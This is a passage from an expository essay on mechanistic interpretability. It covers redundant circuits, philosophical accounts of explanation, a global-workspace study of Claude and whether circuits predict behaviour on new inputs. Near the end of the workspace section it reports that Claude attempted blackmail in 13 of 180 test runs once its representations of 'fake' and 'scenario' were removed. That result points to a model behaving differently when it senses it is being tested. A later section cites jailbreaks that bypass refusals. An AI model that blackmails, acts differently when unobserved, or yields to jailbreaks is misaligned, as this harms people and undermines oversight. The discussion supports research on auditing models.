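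That network does have redundant mechanisms, and they may be common in language models. In *All Circuits Lead to Rome*, Chen, Jin and colleagues (2026) searched GPT-2 for subnetworks that perform indirect object identification (IOI), penalising each new search for reusing connections found in earlier ones. Two of the resulting subnetworks, with 1,158 and 1,289 connections, each chose the right name every time when all connections outside it were set to zero. They shared only 96 connections, or 4.1% of their combined total. Chen, Jin and colleagues call this overlap close to chance, although random sets of these sizes would share about 46.

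They argue that such subnetworks are active in normal use, unlike backup heads, which take over only after an ablation. One of their own results makes this doubtful. When they deleted only the first subnetwork, accuracy fell to 46%, even though the remainder contained 1,193 of the second subnetwork's 1,289 connections. Either the 96 connections that the two subnetworks share are essential, or the second subnetwork works only when the rest of the model is switched off.

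The smallest subnetwork they found has three connections and still gets 86.7% of IOI prompts right. It runs from the input through one early block to a single attention head, then to the output. None of the three connections feeds the part of the head that determines where it attends, so the head cannot pick out "Mary" as the Name Mover Heads do. It may just respond to "John" occurring twice. Such a subnetwork shows that a simple mechanism can solve most IOI prompts, but it is poor evidence of how the whole model solves them.

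How much the subnetworks overlap also depends on what they have to reproduce. With a different search method, two circuits found from different random starts shared as little as 6.4% of their connections when they only had to choose the right name, but at least 34% when they had to match the model's probabilities for every possible next token.

### Whether hard tasks leave fewer solutions

That result fits the contravariance principle, which holds that harder tasks have fewer solutions for a network of a given size. In *Contravariance Theory*, Yamins and Nayebi (2026) prove a version of it. They want to explain why artificial networks resemble brains, so they compare two networks that solve the same task.

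Two networks are weakly aligned at a layer if a linear map, plus a constant, turns one network's values into the other's. They are strongly aligned if their individual units match, apart from scale. The first theorem shows that if two networks are weakly aligned at two adjacent layers, the units that the task uses must match at the earlier layer. Suppose one network has units z1 and z2, and the other has z1 + z2 and z1 − z2. Before ReLU, each pair is a linear function of the other. ReLU puts a bend in the first network's response where z1 is 0, and in the second's where z1 + z2 is 0. A linear map can't change where a bend occurs, so the networks can't be weakly aligned at the next layer if that layer uses those units. If a layer has 100 units and the task can't be solved with fewer than 70 of them, at least 70 must match.

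Under the second theorem, if two networks are weakly aligned at the last layer and have no redundant units, alignment extends back through the earlier layers one at a time. The exceptions make up a vanishingly small share of all possible parameter settings.

Both theorems depend on conditions that nobody has confirmed for large models. The XOR network above has redundant units, since it works with either half missing, and self-repair suggests that language models have redundant units too. Training might also favour the exceptional settings, though Yamins and Nayebi see no reason to expect this. They think real networks probably use a large share of each layer, because larger models keep getting better. But they say researchers still need to measure this, for example by pruning units or retraining narrower networks.

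The evidence from small networks is mixed. Méloux and colleagues found fewer explanations as they gave a network more gates to compute. But Chughtai and colleagues trained 50 networks on S5 from different random starts, and the networks differed in which representations they learned and how many. This doesn't refute the theorems, because the networks were probably not minimal. Most had learned two representations, though one suitable representation is enough to solve the task.

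A more basic limitation is that the theorems compare two networks, whereas identifiability concerns two explanations of one network. If the units of two networks match exactly, any explanation that fits the first will also fit the second, whether it is true or false. Convergence would save researchers a lot of work by letting them carry an explanation from one model to another. But it would not have settled the dispute over group multiplication, because the two teams could have had the same disagreement about a single network.

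## When does a matching structure explain a capability?

A matching structure might redescribe a network without explaining its capability, even if only one algorithm matches the network, the map between them is simple, and no unused direction produced the match. Philosophers disagree about what an explanation has to provide, and four of their answers are relevant to interpretability.

### Four standards for an explanation

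On James Woodward's interventionist account (2003), an explanation identifies what makes a difference to an outcome, and so answers questions about what would have happened if things had been different. A falling barometer predicts a storm but doesn't explain it, because forcing the needle down wouldn't cause one. By this standard, an intervention match is already most of an explanation, because it consists of correct answers to these what-if questions. An account explains more if it answers more of them. Geiger, Harding and Icard adopt this approach, so they hesitate to dismiss even strange maps that give an experimenter full control.

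Mechanists such as Peter Machamer, Lindley Darden and Carl Craver (2000) also ask which parts and activities of the system produce the outcome. David Kaplan and Craver (2011) turned this question into a test for models in neuroscience, the model-to-mechanism mapping requirement. It requires the variables in an explanatory model to correspond to components, activities or organisational features of the real mechanism, and the dependencies between the variables to correspond to causal relations between those components. A model that reproduces a phenomenon without meeting this requirement shows only how the system could work.

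The standard example is the equations that Alan Hodgkin and Andrew Huxley published in 1952 to describe the nerve impulse. The equations predicted the impulse's shape and speed well. One term behaved as if four particles in the cell membrane all had to be in position before potassium could flow. Hodgkin and Huxley warned that the success of the equations was no evidence for this mechanism. Decades later, biologists found that potassium channels have four subunits, each with its own voltage sensor. Mechanists hold that the equations explained how the membrane works only once people knew which of its parts the equations described.

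The usual algorithm for hierarchical equality clearly fails the mapping requirement when applied to the alternative circuit. An experimenter can recover B2 by recoding the circuit's variables, D1 and D2, but no component of the circuit performs B2's function. The algorithm therefore describes only how the circuit could work. The requirement is harder to apply to trained networks because researchers disagree about what their components are. A biologist can isolate a channel, whereas a layer's activations have infinitely many directions. Makelov and colleagues, for example, assumed that individual blocks are meaningful units when they argued against "illusory" directions.

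Robert Cummins (1975) defended a less demanding standard, functional analysis, which explains an ability by breaking it into simpler abilities and showing how they combine. A recipe explains a cook's ability to bake a cake by breaking it into measuring, mixing and heating, without assigning these to different parts of the cook's brain. According to Cummins, an analysis is more interesting when the simpler abilities are much less sophisticated than the original and different in kind, and when the way they are organised explains more of the original ability. The usual algorithm for hierarchical equality does fairly well, since it replaces a judgement about relations between relations with three simple comparisons. The trivial account of adding three numbers does badly, because its only step is the ability that needs explaining.

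Gualtiero Piccinini and Craver (2011) replied that a functional analysis is a sketch of a mechanistic explanation, with parts still to be filled in. How much the missing parts matter depends on what the reader wants to do. An engineer who wants to remove an ability has to know where it is, but someone who only wants to know which mistakes to expect may not need to.

Pragmatic accounts make this dependence on the reader central. Bas van Fraassen (1980) treated an explanation as an answer to a why-question and noted that such questions usually imply a contrast. In indirect object identification (IOI), "Why 'Mary' and not 'John'?" is a different question from "Why a name and not 'the'?" Miller and colleagues' advice on ablation fits this distinction, since they recommend mean ablation for the first question and zero ablation for the second. Geiger, Harding and Icard likewise judge an explanation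 partly by whether it suits the goals, background knowledge and limitations of the people who use it. But a false account can satisfy its users, so this standard is better for choosing among accurate explanations than for deciding which are accurate.

### When B2 represents something

Saying that a network compares the second pair and stores the result in B2 also attributes content to part of the network. In 2023 Jacqueline Harding proposed three conditions for saying that an internal state represents a property in the context of a task. Geiger, Harding and Icard apply them to B2, using the property that the two faces in a pair have the same expression.

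- **Information:** the state carries information about the property. B2 does, because in ordinary runs its value always agrees with whether the expressions match.
- **Use:** the system uses that information to perform the task. The algorithm needs the correct value of B2 to get the correct answer.
- **Misrepresentation:** the state can be wrong about the property. If both faces are smiling and an experimenter sets B2 to "different", B2 has the wrong value, and the answer will be wrong too as long as B1 is right.

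In the small handwritten network from the section on causal abstraction, the neurons u3 and u4 together play B2's causal role, so together they represent whether the second pair matches. This reasoning assumes that the inputs and outputs already have content, because B2 could not stand for a relation between faces if nothing made the inputs stand for faces.

The use condition requires the system itself to use the information, so a high interchange intervention accuracy (IIA) is not enough to meet it. The table program's log fails the condition because the program never reads the log. The carry match in Llama 3.1 8B may fail it too, since removing the matched subspace barely affects addition.

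### Accuracy against simplicity

The misrepresentation condition creates a puzzle about the imperfect network from the section on causal abstraction. That network treats one mismatched pair as a match. Suppose there are ten shapes, and the network makes this mistake only when the second pair is a circle followed by an oval. It then answers 100 of the 10,000 possible questions wrongly, one for each possible first pair.

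Under the usual algorithm, B2 is wrong about this pair, which explains all 100 mistakes. We could instead write the exception into the algorithm. Its variable B2* would then be "same" if the second pair matches or is a circle followed by an oval, and B2* would never be wrong. Under this revised algorithm, the network correctly detects an odd property and makes no internal mistakes. To say that the network misrepresents the pair, a researcher has to prefer the less accurate algorithm.

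One reason to explain a network by the algorithm it usually follows, even though it sometimes gives wrong answers, is that a simpler algorithm may be more useful for prediction. Geiger, Harding and Icard offer another reason, which comes from the philosopher Cameron Buckner. If a larger system treats the network's wrong answers as errors and corrects them, the usual algorithm is an ideal that the system moves towards.

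Which algorithm gives the simpler description depends on how much behaviour the description has to cover, so simplicity alone doesn't settle the matter. One way to measure simplicity is to count the bits needed to reproduce the network's answers. With the usual algorithm, we would have to list which 100 of the 10,000 answers are wrong, which takes about 800 bits. With the more accurate algorithm, we would only have to name the exceptional pair out of 90 mismatched pairs, which takes about 7 bits, so the description of the full set is far shorter. But someone who tested only 50 random questions would have a 61% chance of seeing no mistakes, in which case they would have no reason to add an exception.

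A researcher could also write the exact algorithm as "the usual rule, with one exception", which predicts every answer and still marks the odd case as odd. But the researcher needs independent evidence that the case is an exception, since anyone could protect a false algorithm by calling each of its failures a misrepresentation. Such evidence might be that the network's activations for circles and ovals are unusually close together, so that the comparison receives nearly identical inputs. That would explain why only this pair fails.

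### Explanations that the network already contains

Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, side largely with the mechanists. They argue that a network that generalises has learned structure from its training data, and that its internal computations amount to an implicit explanation of its behaviour, which researchers can try to extract. They define mechanistic interpretability by four properties of the explanations it produces:

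- **Model-level:** they concern the network itself, not the product or wider system around it.
- **Ontic:** they refer to things that exist in the network, whether or not people find them intuitive.
- **Causal-mechanistic:** they trace the steps from cause to effect, so a correlation is not enough.
- **Falsifiable:** an experiment could show that they are wrong.

They also distinguish two kinds of faithfulness. An explanation is behaviourally faithful if it gives the same outputs as the model. It is explanatorily faithful over some range of data to the extent that the activations it predicts at each layer closely match the model's.

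Explanatory faithfulness is the better goal, but this definition requires only that states match. An account in which the table program works out its answers from its log would meet the definition perfectly, even though it is false. We therefore have to rely heavily on the causal-mechanistic condition to rule out such accounts.

A complete copy of the network would have perfect explanatory faithfulness, but it wouldn't help anyone understand the network. Ayonrinde and Jaburi therefore connect understanding with compression: an explanation should be shorter than the observations it covers, and people should be able to reproduce or predict those observations from it. They add that compression isn't sufficient, since a zip file is shorter than the original but no easier to understand. They also think that each model has only one idealised explanation. That is compatible with the many partial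 accounts in the previous section, because a full description of a network with redundant circuits would include all those accounts. But the full description might be too long for anyone to follow. Ayonrinde and Jaburi acknowledge that their project depends on the Principle of Explanatory Optimism, the conjecture that humans can understand the algorithms that generalising networks learn.

In a companion paper, they judge explanations by their explanatory virtues, such as accuracy, simplicity and breadth of scope. They also want explanations to be hard to vary, a virtue they take from the physicist David Deutsch, meaning that changing a detail would ruin the explanation. The carry match lacks this virtue. Sutter and colleagues could train the same kind of map to change the answer by 7 almost as reliably as by 10, so the method depended very little on how carrying works. The virtues can conflict,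 as accuracy and simplicity did for the circle and oval, and listing them doesn't settle how to weigh them against each other.

Williams and colleagues argue more broadly that interpretability researchers need philosophers as continuing partners to clarify their concepts and refine their methods. Two objections have some force. Researchers found the Name Mover Heads without first agreeing on what a mechanism is. Philosophers don't agree on that either, so consulting them may only bring their disputes into the field. But Harding's conditions help separate information that a network contains from information that it uses, and researchers who know where the accounts of explanation differ can state more precisely what their evidence supports.

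### A global workspace in Claude

These standards apply to the prominent claim in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues, 2026) that Anthropic's Claude models have something like the global workspace that some neuroscientists attribute to the brain. According to global workspace theory, the brain has many specialised processors that work in parallel, mostly outside awareness. Information becomes consciously accessible when it enters a shared workspace of limited capacity, which broadcasts it to the processors. Anthropic's summary for general readers, *A global workspace in language models* (2026), contrasts planning where to go shopping with adjusting one's posture, which people do without noticing. Gurnee and colleagues claim only a similarity of function and take no position on whether Claude has subjective experience.

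The theory describes a type of organisation, not an algorithm with exact functions, so researchers can't calculate an IIA for it. Gurnee and colleagues instead looked for internal representations with the properties the workspace has in the theory. They mainly studied Claude Sonnet 4.5, a 2025 model.

They found these representations with a new method called the Jacobian lens. The Jacobian is a matrix that approximates how a small change to the activations at one layer affects the final layer, for the current word and later ones. They averaged this matrix over a thousand prompts and combined it with the model's output weights, which gave one direction per layer for every token in the model's vocabulary. Moving the activations along the direction for "spider", for example, makes the model more likely, on average, to say "spider" now or later. The J-space consists of activations that combine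 a few of these directions, typically no more than 25.

They identified three structural signatures of a workspace: a middle band of layers, limited capacity and broadcast. They also tested whether content enters the workspace suddenly, which the neural version of the theory calls ignition. The table lists these and other features of the theory alongside the evidence.

| Feature of the theory | What they found in Claude | How they tested it |
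|---|---|---|
| Content appears after initial processing | Coherent content from about 38% to 92% of the model's depth | Statistics of the lens and its readouts |
| Limited capacity | About 25 directions active at once, explaining at most 10% of the variance in activations | Breaking activations into lens directions |
| Broadcast | The next block amplifies these directions up to about 10 times as much as random ones, and some attention heads copy them selectively | Analysing weights and ablating heads |
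| Sudden entry | Blends of two country names settle on one country, starting at about 38% of depth | Altering the input |
| Specialised, separate processors | Not shown | None |
| A mechanism that selects content | Not identified | None |
| Recurrent loops | Absent within a single pass through the model | Known from the architecture |

The evidence for the middle band and limited capacity comes mostly from measuring the model without altering it. Broadcast has stronger causal support. Gurnee and colleagues ablated the 1% of attention heads in the workspace layers that best copied J-space directions. The rate at which the model reported a concept inserted into its activations fell from 54% to 9%. Ablating the same number of random heads in the same layers did not reduce reporting. Ablating the selected heads changed the model's top next-word prediction at 5% of positions, compared with 2%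 for the random heads, so these heads mattered much more for reporting than for ordinary prediction.

### What happened when they changed the contents

The interventions on individual concepts provide good evidence by Woodward's standard. Given "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", Claude answers 8. The word "spider" appears in the lens's readout at intermediate layers, though not in the prompt or the answer. When Gurnee and colleagues swapped the "spider" direction for the "ant" direction, the answer became 6. Similar swaps gave the intended answer on 70% of 50 two-step questions.

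To test whether other directions would work just as well as the J-space, the researchers located each unspoken concept by a separate method and split its direction into a part inside the J-space and a remainder outside it. Across 90 questions, swapping the inside part gave the intended answer 61% of the time, although that part typically made up only 10% to 15% of the variance. Swapping the much larger remainder succeeded 28% of the time. This fell to 6% when the researchers also held the relevant J-space values fixed, so the remainder seems to work mostly by changing the J-space later in the computation.

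Another experiment shows why Harding's conditions have to refer to a task. Claude read a passage in Spanish, and "Spanish" appeared in the J-space whatever it had to do next. After the researchers replaced "Spanish" with "French", Claude identified the passage as French and named Victor Hugo when asked for a famous author in that language. But when asked to continue the passage, it wrote fluent Spanish. The J-space carried the same information in both cases, but Claude used it only to answer the questions. Something outside the J-space must determine which language it writes in.

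The evidence for broadcast to many different operations is weaker. The researchers swapped one concept for another in the same way across 16 types of question, such as those asking for a country's capital, language or continent. The model gave the intended answer in 76 of 192 trials, or 101 when they doubled the strength of the swap. Swaps worked best for countries and badly for number words. Gurnee and colleagues suggest that the model may calculate with small numbers outside the workspace, or that the lens may miss how the model represents them. If researchers can attribute any failure to the lens, a failed swap will never count against the theory, so they need an independent way to check which explanation is right.

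### Which workspace claim the evidence supports

The full theory would not count as an explanation of Claude under Kaplan and Craver's requirement. The J-space could correspond to the workspace, and the copying heads to part of the broadcast system, but nobody has found counterparts for the specialised processors or the mechanism that selects content. The neuroscientists who helped develop the theory are more favourable. In *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, a collection that Anthropic invited, Dehaene, Naccache and colleagues (2026) call the finding a landmark in consciousness research. They consider many anatomical differences irrelevant to whether a machine can have a workspace, and suggest that successive layers could partly replace the brain's recurrent loops.

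They also list gaps. In their first draft, they objected that the paper had not shown sudden, competitive entry into the workspace. Anthropic's researchers then added the experiment with blended country names, which supports sudden entry, and another in which holding a concept in mind moderately reduced arithmetic performance. A capacity of 25 also seemed high compared with the usual estimate of three or four items in human working memory, though several directions can express one idea. When Claude read lists of unrelated words, only about six of them were present across the workspace layers, and one or two in any single layer.

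In the same collection, Butlin, Shiller and colleagues separate three claims of increasing strength. The first is that some of Claude's representations are available for report and flexible reasoning, which they think the paper strongly supports. The second is that these representations form a unified stream, with shared mechanisms that control what enters and how it affects the rest of the model. They see signs of this but are not convinced. The third is that the stream has the full structure of a global workspace, including specialised processors that all receive the same broadcast.

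They also worry that the method may have produced some of the signatures. The lens picks out directions because they have large effects on the model's later outputs, so it is less surprising that later components amplify them. The researchers compared these directions with random ones and with the outputs of single neurons, neither of which were chosen for large effects. A better comparison would use directions that affect the output just as strongly but don't correspond to individual words. The lens is also limited by its vocabulary. A concept such as "prompt injection" has no single token, so the true workspace, if there is one, may only partly overlap with the J-space. The collection also includes Neel Nanda's replication of some of the findings on a model with public weights, so the evidence does not come only from Anthropic's models.

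### What the match would explain

If the workspace account is right, it explains why Claude can report some of the information it uses but not all of it. When Claude continues a text with lines of fixed width, it starts new lines at about the right place, but no character count appears in the J-space. When it is asked for the length of a line, numbers do appear there, and it answers "46". Swapping numbers in the forties for numbers in the sixties changes the reported length to 65, but the same swap has no effect on where Claude breaks lines. The account does not explain how Claude counts the characters. In Cummins's terms, it describes how the model's abilities are organised but leaves most of the individual abilities unanalysed.

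The account also fits a broader set of results. When Gurnee and colleagues suppressed the ten most active J-space directions at each position, the model's performance on two-step questions fell, nearly to zero in the strongest version. Its performance on multiple-choice questions and sentiment judgements was almost unaffected. Under suppression, the model also did better on school mathematics problems when it could write out its working, as we would expect if writing partly replaced holding intermediate results internally.

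It is less clear that the theory predicted this pattern. Gurnee and colleagues expected flexible tasks to need the J-space and automatic ones to bypass it, but they say they can't tell in advance which group an arbitrary task belongs to. They suggest defining "automatic" tasks as those that don't depend on the J-space. Automatic tasks would then bypass the J-space by definition, and no experiment could show otherwise.

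Using tasks that psychologists had already classified in research on people avoids this circularity. Dehaene and colleagues proposed several. In one, Claude reads a passage that implies a concept, such as France, without naming it. It must then either name the concept or name something else of the same kind. In people, naming something else requires conscious control over an automatic response. Removing the concept's direction from the early workspace layers left naming almost intact but made Claude about five times as likely to fail when it was supposed to avoid the concept. This supports the theory better than sorting tasks after the fact, because the distinction between the two instructions came from that earlier research.

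An auditor may not need the full theory. Claude Sonnet 4.5 attempted blackmail in none of 180 runs of a test that gave it the chance. After Gurnee and colleagues removed directions for words such as "fake" and "scenario", it attempted blackmail in 13 of 180. The auditor mainly needs to know that these representations affect the model's behaviour, which requires only the weakest of the three claims. Using the lens to show that a model has no dangerous plan would require much more, and Gurnee and colleagues warn that well-practised misbehaviour might bypass the J-space.

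## Does a matched mechanism predict behaviour on new inputs?

An auditor who relies on a mechanistic account will usually apply it to untested inputs. Geiger, Harding and Icard see this as the reason an algorithm can match a network without explaining its capability. Researchers see only a small sample of what a model does, and most tasks have no precise boundary.

Geiger, Harding and Icard give the example of a child who succeeds at hierarchical equality with a pair of shapes and a pair of faces. We might suppose that she follows the usual algorithm, in which B1 compares the shapes and B2 compares the expressions. If she can also tell an upward arrow from a downward one, she should succeed when arrows replace the faces, because B2 can compare arrows in the same way and the final step doesn't change. If she fails, they would conclude that the original test did not measure the general ability,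 and that B2 represents sameness only within a limited domain.

A network's variables may similarly apply to only a narrow range of inputs. Distributed alignment search (DAS) fits its map to particular inputs, so it may find a variable that exists only on those inputs. An account extends to arrows only if the network itself turns them into the right value of B2.

There is some reason to expect a real algorithm to predict behaviour on new inputs. People who propose algorithms look for short, general ones, and Geiger, Harding and Icard cite evidence that networks which generalise also tend towards short descriptions. They call the evidence that generalisation emerges together with algorithmic structure "suggestive", and give a study of modular addition as an example.

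### An algorithm that forms before the score rises

In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda and colleagues (2023) trained a small transformer to add two numbers and give the remainder after division by 113. For 100 + 20, the answer is 7. The network saw 30% of the possible pairs in training. It soon memorised them but did badly on the rest. Much later, its performance on the unseen pairs improved sharply. Researchers call this delayed generalisation grokking.

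The finished network treats numbers roughly like positions on a clock face. It represents each number by the sines and cosines of a few angles, combines them so that the angles add, and favours the answer whose position matches the sum. Nanda and colleagues removed the frequencies of these sines and cosines from the network's output at saved stages of training. This began to hurt performance on the training pairs well before the score on unseen pairs rose, so the algorithm was forming while the test score barely changed.

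This is good evidence that internal structure can reveal a coming change in behaviour. But the researchers knew which frequencies to track only because they had already analysed a network that generalised. The task also has just 12,769 possible inputs, so the "new inputs" are only the members of that small set that were left out of training.

### Predicting which answers are right

Huang, Tao and colleagues (2025), in *Internal Causal Mechanisms Robustly Predict Language Model Out-of-Distribution Behaviors*, tried to predict whether each answer from a language model, mainly Llama-3-8B-Instruct, was right. They took algorithms that earlier studies had proposed, used DAS to locate a key variable on ordinary prompts, and then changed the prompts in ways that shouldn't matter to the algorithm.

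They used five tasks:

- **IOI:** give the name that is not repeated, as in the earlier indirect object identification studies.
- **PriceTag:** say whether a price lies between two others.
- **RAVEL:** name the country a city is in.
- **MMLU:** answer multiple-choice exam questions.
- **UnlearnHP:** obey an instruction to pretend not to know the Harry Potter books.

Their first method, counterfactual simulation, tests whether the located variable still plays the same role on a new prompt. In IOI, the variable records whether the answer is the first or the second name. Suppose the model answers a new prompt with the first name. The researchers copy the variable's activations from that run into runs on ordinary prompts that the model had answered correctly. If the variable holds "first", the model should now give the first name in each of those prompts. The more often it does, the higher the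 probability the method assigns to the original answer being right.

The second method, value probing, trains a linear classifier to tell the variable's values apart on ordinary prompts. If the classifier has low confidence on the activations from a new prompt, the method predicts that the model will answer incorrectly. This takes less compute than the first method because it needs no extra runs of the model for each prediction.

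Huang and colleagues compared these methods with two kinds of baseline. Confidence scores use the probability the model assigns to its own output. Correctness probes are classifiers trained directly on examples of right and wrong answers, without any hypothesis about the mechanism. The measure is AUC-ROC, the probability that a method scores a random right answer above a random wrong one, so 0.5 is chance. The table gives one change for each task and, for confidence, shows the best of four variants.

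| Task and change | Model's accuracy | Confidence | Probe at last token of prompt | Value probing | Counterfactual simulation |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| IOI, names in Chinese | 98% → 83% | 0.767 | 0.607 | 0.611 | 0.997 |
| PriceTag, new currency symbol | 96% → 91% | 0.631 | 0.627 | 0.777 | 0.856 |
| RAVEL, template in another language | 90% → 86% | 0.908 | 0.808 | 0.691 | 0.939 |
| MMLU, added distracting option | 65% → 55% | 0.770 | 0.694 | 0.774 | 0.810 |
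| UnlearnHP, reworded question | 97% → 92% | 0.739 | 0.648 | 0.649 | 0.772 |

Counterfactual simulation did best on eight of the ten changes tested, and its average score was 13.84% higher than that of the earlier methods. It had no such advantage on unchanged prompts, where a probe at the last token beat it on PriceTag (0.955 against 0.907) and UnlearnHP (0.940 against 0.919).

Another experiment on RAVEL shows why the difference appears when conditions change. The prompt contained two worked examples, both with cities from the same country. The model was right 89% of the time with Vietnamese cities and 72% with Surinamese cities. The best confidence score fell from 0.933 to 0.739 between these conditions, but counterfactual simulation stayed at about 0.93. The model's confidence became a worse guide as it made more mistakes, while the located variable remained about as reliable.

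### Where the predictions failed

Counterfactual simulation helped little on MMLU. The proposed algorithm covers only how the model selects one of the lettered options, not the law or algebra needed to answer the question. On unchanged MMLU questions, simulation scored 0.785, below the 0.810 for confidence. Huang and colleagues regard the modest gain on changed questions as a sign that partial knowledge of a mechanism can still help. That seems fair, but the algorithm leaves out most of what makes an exam question hard.

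High interchange intervention accuracy (IIA) did not guarantee good predictions. Across the variables and layers the researchers tested, IIA and prediction quality generally rose together, but the relationship disappeared as IIA approached 1. Some activations in early layers gave strong control over the answer but poorly predicted whether it was right. The researchers suggest that the model computes these early values easily whether or not it goes on to answer correctly. For example, it might always register which city a question names but still fail to recall the country. Copying the city's activations would change the answer as the algorithm requires, but those activations would look the same before a right answer and a wrong one.

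For IOI, the paper describes two sources for the value the variable should hold, the prompt and the model's answer, but doesn't specify which one produced the near-perfect scores. Taking the value from the prompt requires working out the correct answer, and someone who can do that could check the model's answer directly. If the value comes from the model's answer instead, a model that clearly computes the wrong position and then acts on it will look consistent.

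In both cases, the researcher needs the model's activations on the new prompt. The method can therefore flag a doubtful answer once the model has processed the prompt, which would be useful for monitoring. But a developer can't use it to predict which kinds of prompt will cause trouble.

### Predicting the particular error

Predicting that an answer will be wrong is easier than predicting what the model will say instead. In IOI the two tasks are nearly the same, because Huang and colleagues excluded answers that were not one of the names, which leaves only one possible error. RAVEL has 158 countries, so a model that is wrong about a city's country could give any of 157 wrong answers. Huang and colleagues did not try to predict which one it would give.

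The arrow test shows that an error can reveal much more. Suppose a network has learned hierarchical equality with shapes in the first pair and faces in the second. We give it 100 questions with arrows in place of faces, 25 of each type in the table. On the general account, B2 compares any two objects, whereas on a narrow account it recognises only matching faces and so holds "different" for every pair of arrows.

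| Shapes | Arrows | Right answer | General account | Narrow account |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| same | same | yes | yes | no |
| same | different | no | no | no |
| different | same | no | no | yes |
| different | different | yes | yes | yes |

The narrow account predicts a score of 50%, but guessing would produce the same score, so only the pattern of errors can distinguish them. If the network is wrong on all 50 questions with matching arrows and right on the other 50, the narrow account has predicted every answer, including the wrong ones. If the errors are scattered across all four rows, neither account is useful for these inputs.

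*Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?* (2025) comes closer to this kind of prediction. It studies models that learned to classify strings of brackets from examples that fit two rules equally well. One rule requires equal numbers of opening and closing brackets, and the other requires the brackets to nest properly. The string ")(" satisfies only the first. The study uses a model's internal structure on ordinary strings to predict which rule the model will apply to strings where the rules disagree. Models with a certain type of attention head usually applied the nesting rule.

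In one version of the experiment, however, ablating the structures that predicted the rule did not change the models' behaviour on the new strings. The structures indicated the rule but did not help carry it out, so predictive success alone does not prove that a structure is part of the mechanism.

### Do circuits carry over to new data?

A simpler prediction to test is that a circuit's components will also produce the behaviour on other inputs. The results are uneven. *Discursive Circuits* (2025) studies how language models process relations between statements, such as one giving the reason for another. Circuits found on one collection of labelled texts worked well on other collections, and better than an IOI circuit or random connections. They did worst on a collection built on a different theory of these relations, where a circuit of 100 connections reached only 50% faithfulness.

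The 2026 evidence includes clearer failures. *Where Animacy Lives in Large Language Models* (2026) examines how models use the distinction between living and non-living things to complete sentences. The circuits had 85% faithfulness on the original task. They often still worked when only the sentences or only the type of completion changed, but often failed when both changed. The full models could still do the changed task, and new circuits found for it did better than the original ones. So the original circuits captured only part of how the models handle animacy.

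*Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* (2026) reports seven pairs of task variants for which neither variant's circuit worked on the other. Three of these pairs, one each in GPT-2, Qwen2.5 and Llama, compare IOI with ordinary names to IOI with letters as labels. People would call both variants the same task, so researchers who report "the IOI circuit" need to specify which prompts they mean.

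In an extreme example, *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs* (2026) found a separate circuit in GPT-2 for each prompt. Two of these circuits, with 712 and 754 connections, shared only 12.6% of their combined total. On the second prompt, the full model gave the right answer a probability 0.12 higher than the wrong one, but the first prompt's circuit gave the wrong answer a probability 0.22 higher than the right one. The second prompt's circuit did work on the first prompt. This is a single pair, and a circuit fitted to one prompt is bound to be fragile, but it shows that a circuit can favour the wrong answer on a similar input.

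A successful transfer isn't conclusive either, because a false account can work on new inputs as long as the coincidence it relies on still holds. Yavuz's twelve neurons still mattered on new capital-city questions, and the map that let topic control sentiment still worked on new words.

### What kind of evidence a prediction needs

*Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (Joshi, Mueller and colleagues, 2026) traces many such failures to claims that go beyond the evidence. It sorts evidence using Judea Pearl's hierarchy, which runs from observations through interventions to counterfactuals, or what would have happened in a particular case if something had been different. Its main example is a model that refuses harmful requests but can be made to comply by a prompt called a jailbreak.

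| Evidence | Question | What a positive result supports | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Observational | Do the activations at this layer differ when the model refuses? | People can read refusal from this layer | Whether the layer produces refusal |
| Interventional | Does changing these activations change how often the model refuses? | They affect refusal under the tested conditions | Whether this is the only mechanism, or works on new jailbreaks |
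| Counterfactual | On this jailbroken prompt, what change would have made the model refuse? | That change would have worked on this prompt | Whether it would work on others |

A review of 186 claims from 50 interpretability papers concluded that roughly half could be read as stronger than the evidence. That proportion depends on how readers interpret verbs such as "encodes" and "mediates", which some researchers use loosely, so it reflects unclear wording more than false findings.

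All three kinds of evidence need a further assumption about what stays the same before they can support predictions about new prompts. The theory of transportability sets out when a causal relation found in one setting should hold in another. Suppose that in all the available text, positive reviews are about films and negative ones are about restaurants. A method that learns from natural variation can't separate sentiment from topic in this text, so a direction labelled "sentiment" may fail on a positive restaurant review. The assumption that failed is specific, and a researcher could have checked it beforehand. But Joshi and colleagues acknowledge that nobody has yet shown that this approach can forecast failures in real models.

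Their account of counterfactuals is less convincing for neural networks. The conference version, *Position*, groups counterfactuals with predictions about unseen examples and calls them "often unverifiable in current studies". But a researcher can test a prediction about a new prompt by running the model on it, and can rerun the jailbroken prompt with altered activations, since the parameters haven't changed. Questions about concepts remain hard, such as whether the model would have refused if it had recognised the request as harmful, because the researcher must already know which change in activations amounts to recognising harm.

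### Structure that changes

One could object that this work isn't worth the effort because developers keep training and replacing their models, so a mechanism found today may be gone in the next version. In the three-pair equality task, simple maps matched one of the algorithms well at one stage of training and less well later, which gives the objection some support. The bracket study also raises the possibility that remnants of earlier rules still affect a model's answers on unfamiliar inputs.

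But behavioural results go out of date too, since a benchmark score for one version of a model doesn't guarantee the score of the next. The objection is stronger when it is about effort, because rerunning a benchmark takes much less work than finding a mechanism again. Researchers could save some of that work by first applying the old map, without retraining it, to the new version. If IIA stays high on the same tests and the controls still hold, they have some reason to keep the account. If IIA falls, they can fit a new map to see whether the variable has moved or disappeared.

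This approach measures persistence but does not predict it. Geiger, Harding and Icard point out that to explain what a system will do after more training, one also needs to know how it learns. The clock-like algorithm for modular addition describes how the finished network gets its answers, but not what would happen if someone then trained the network on multiplication. Huang and colleagues' study doesn't test the effect of further training either, because it changed the prompts and kept the model fixed.

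### What a fair test would fix in advance

Before running the arrow questions, a researcher should record the version of the network, the algorithm and the alignment map, and then keep the map fixed. Refitting it to arrows would test only whether B2 can be found there. The researcher should also write down the answer each account predicts for each question, including any wrong answers, and decide how to treat outputs other than "yes" or "no".

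The choice of questions matters as much as their number. A thousand new questions about faces would not help researchers choose between the general and narrow accounts. *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation* (2026) gives the example of a translation system that seems gender-biased. Researchers can attribute the bias to the system's use of gender itself or to its use of professions as a proxy, and both explanations are reproducible. To learn which explanation should guide a repair, researchers need to test inputs for which the two lead to different predictions.

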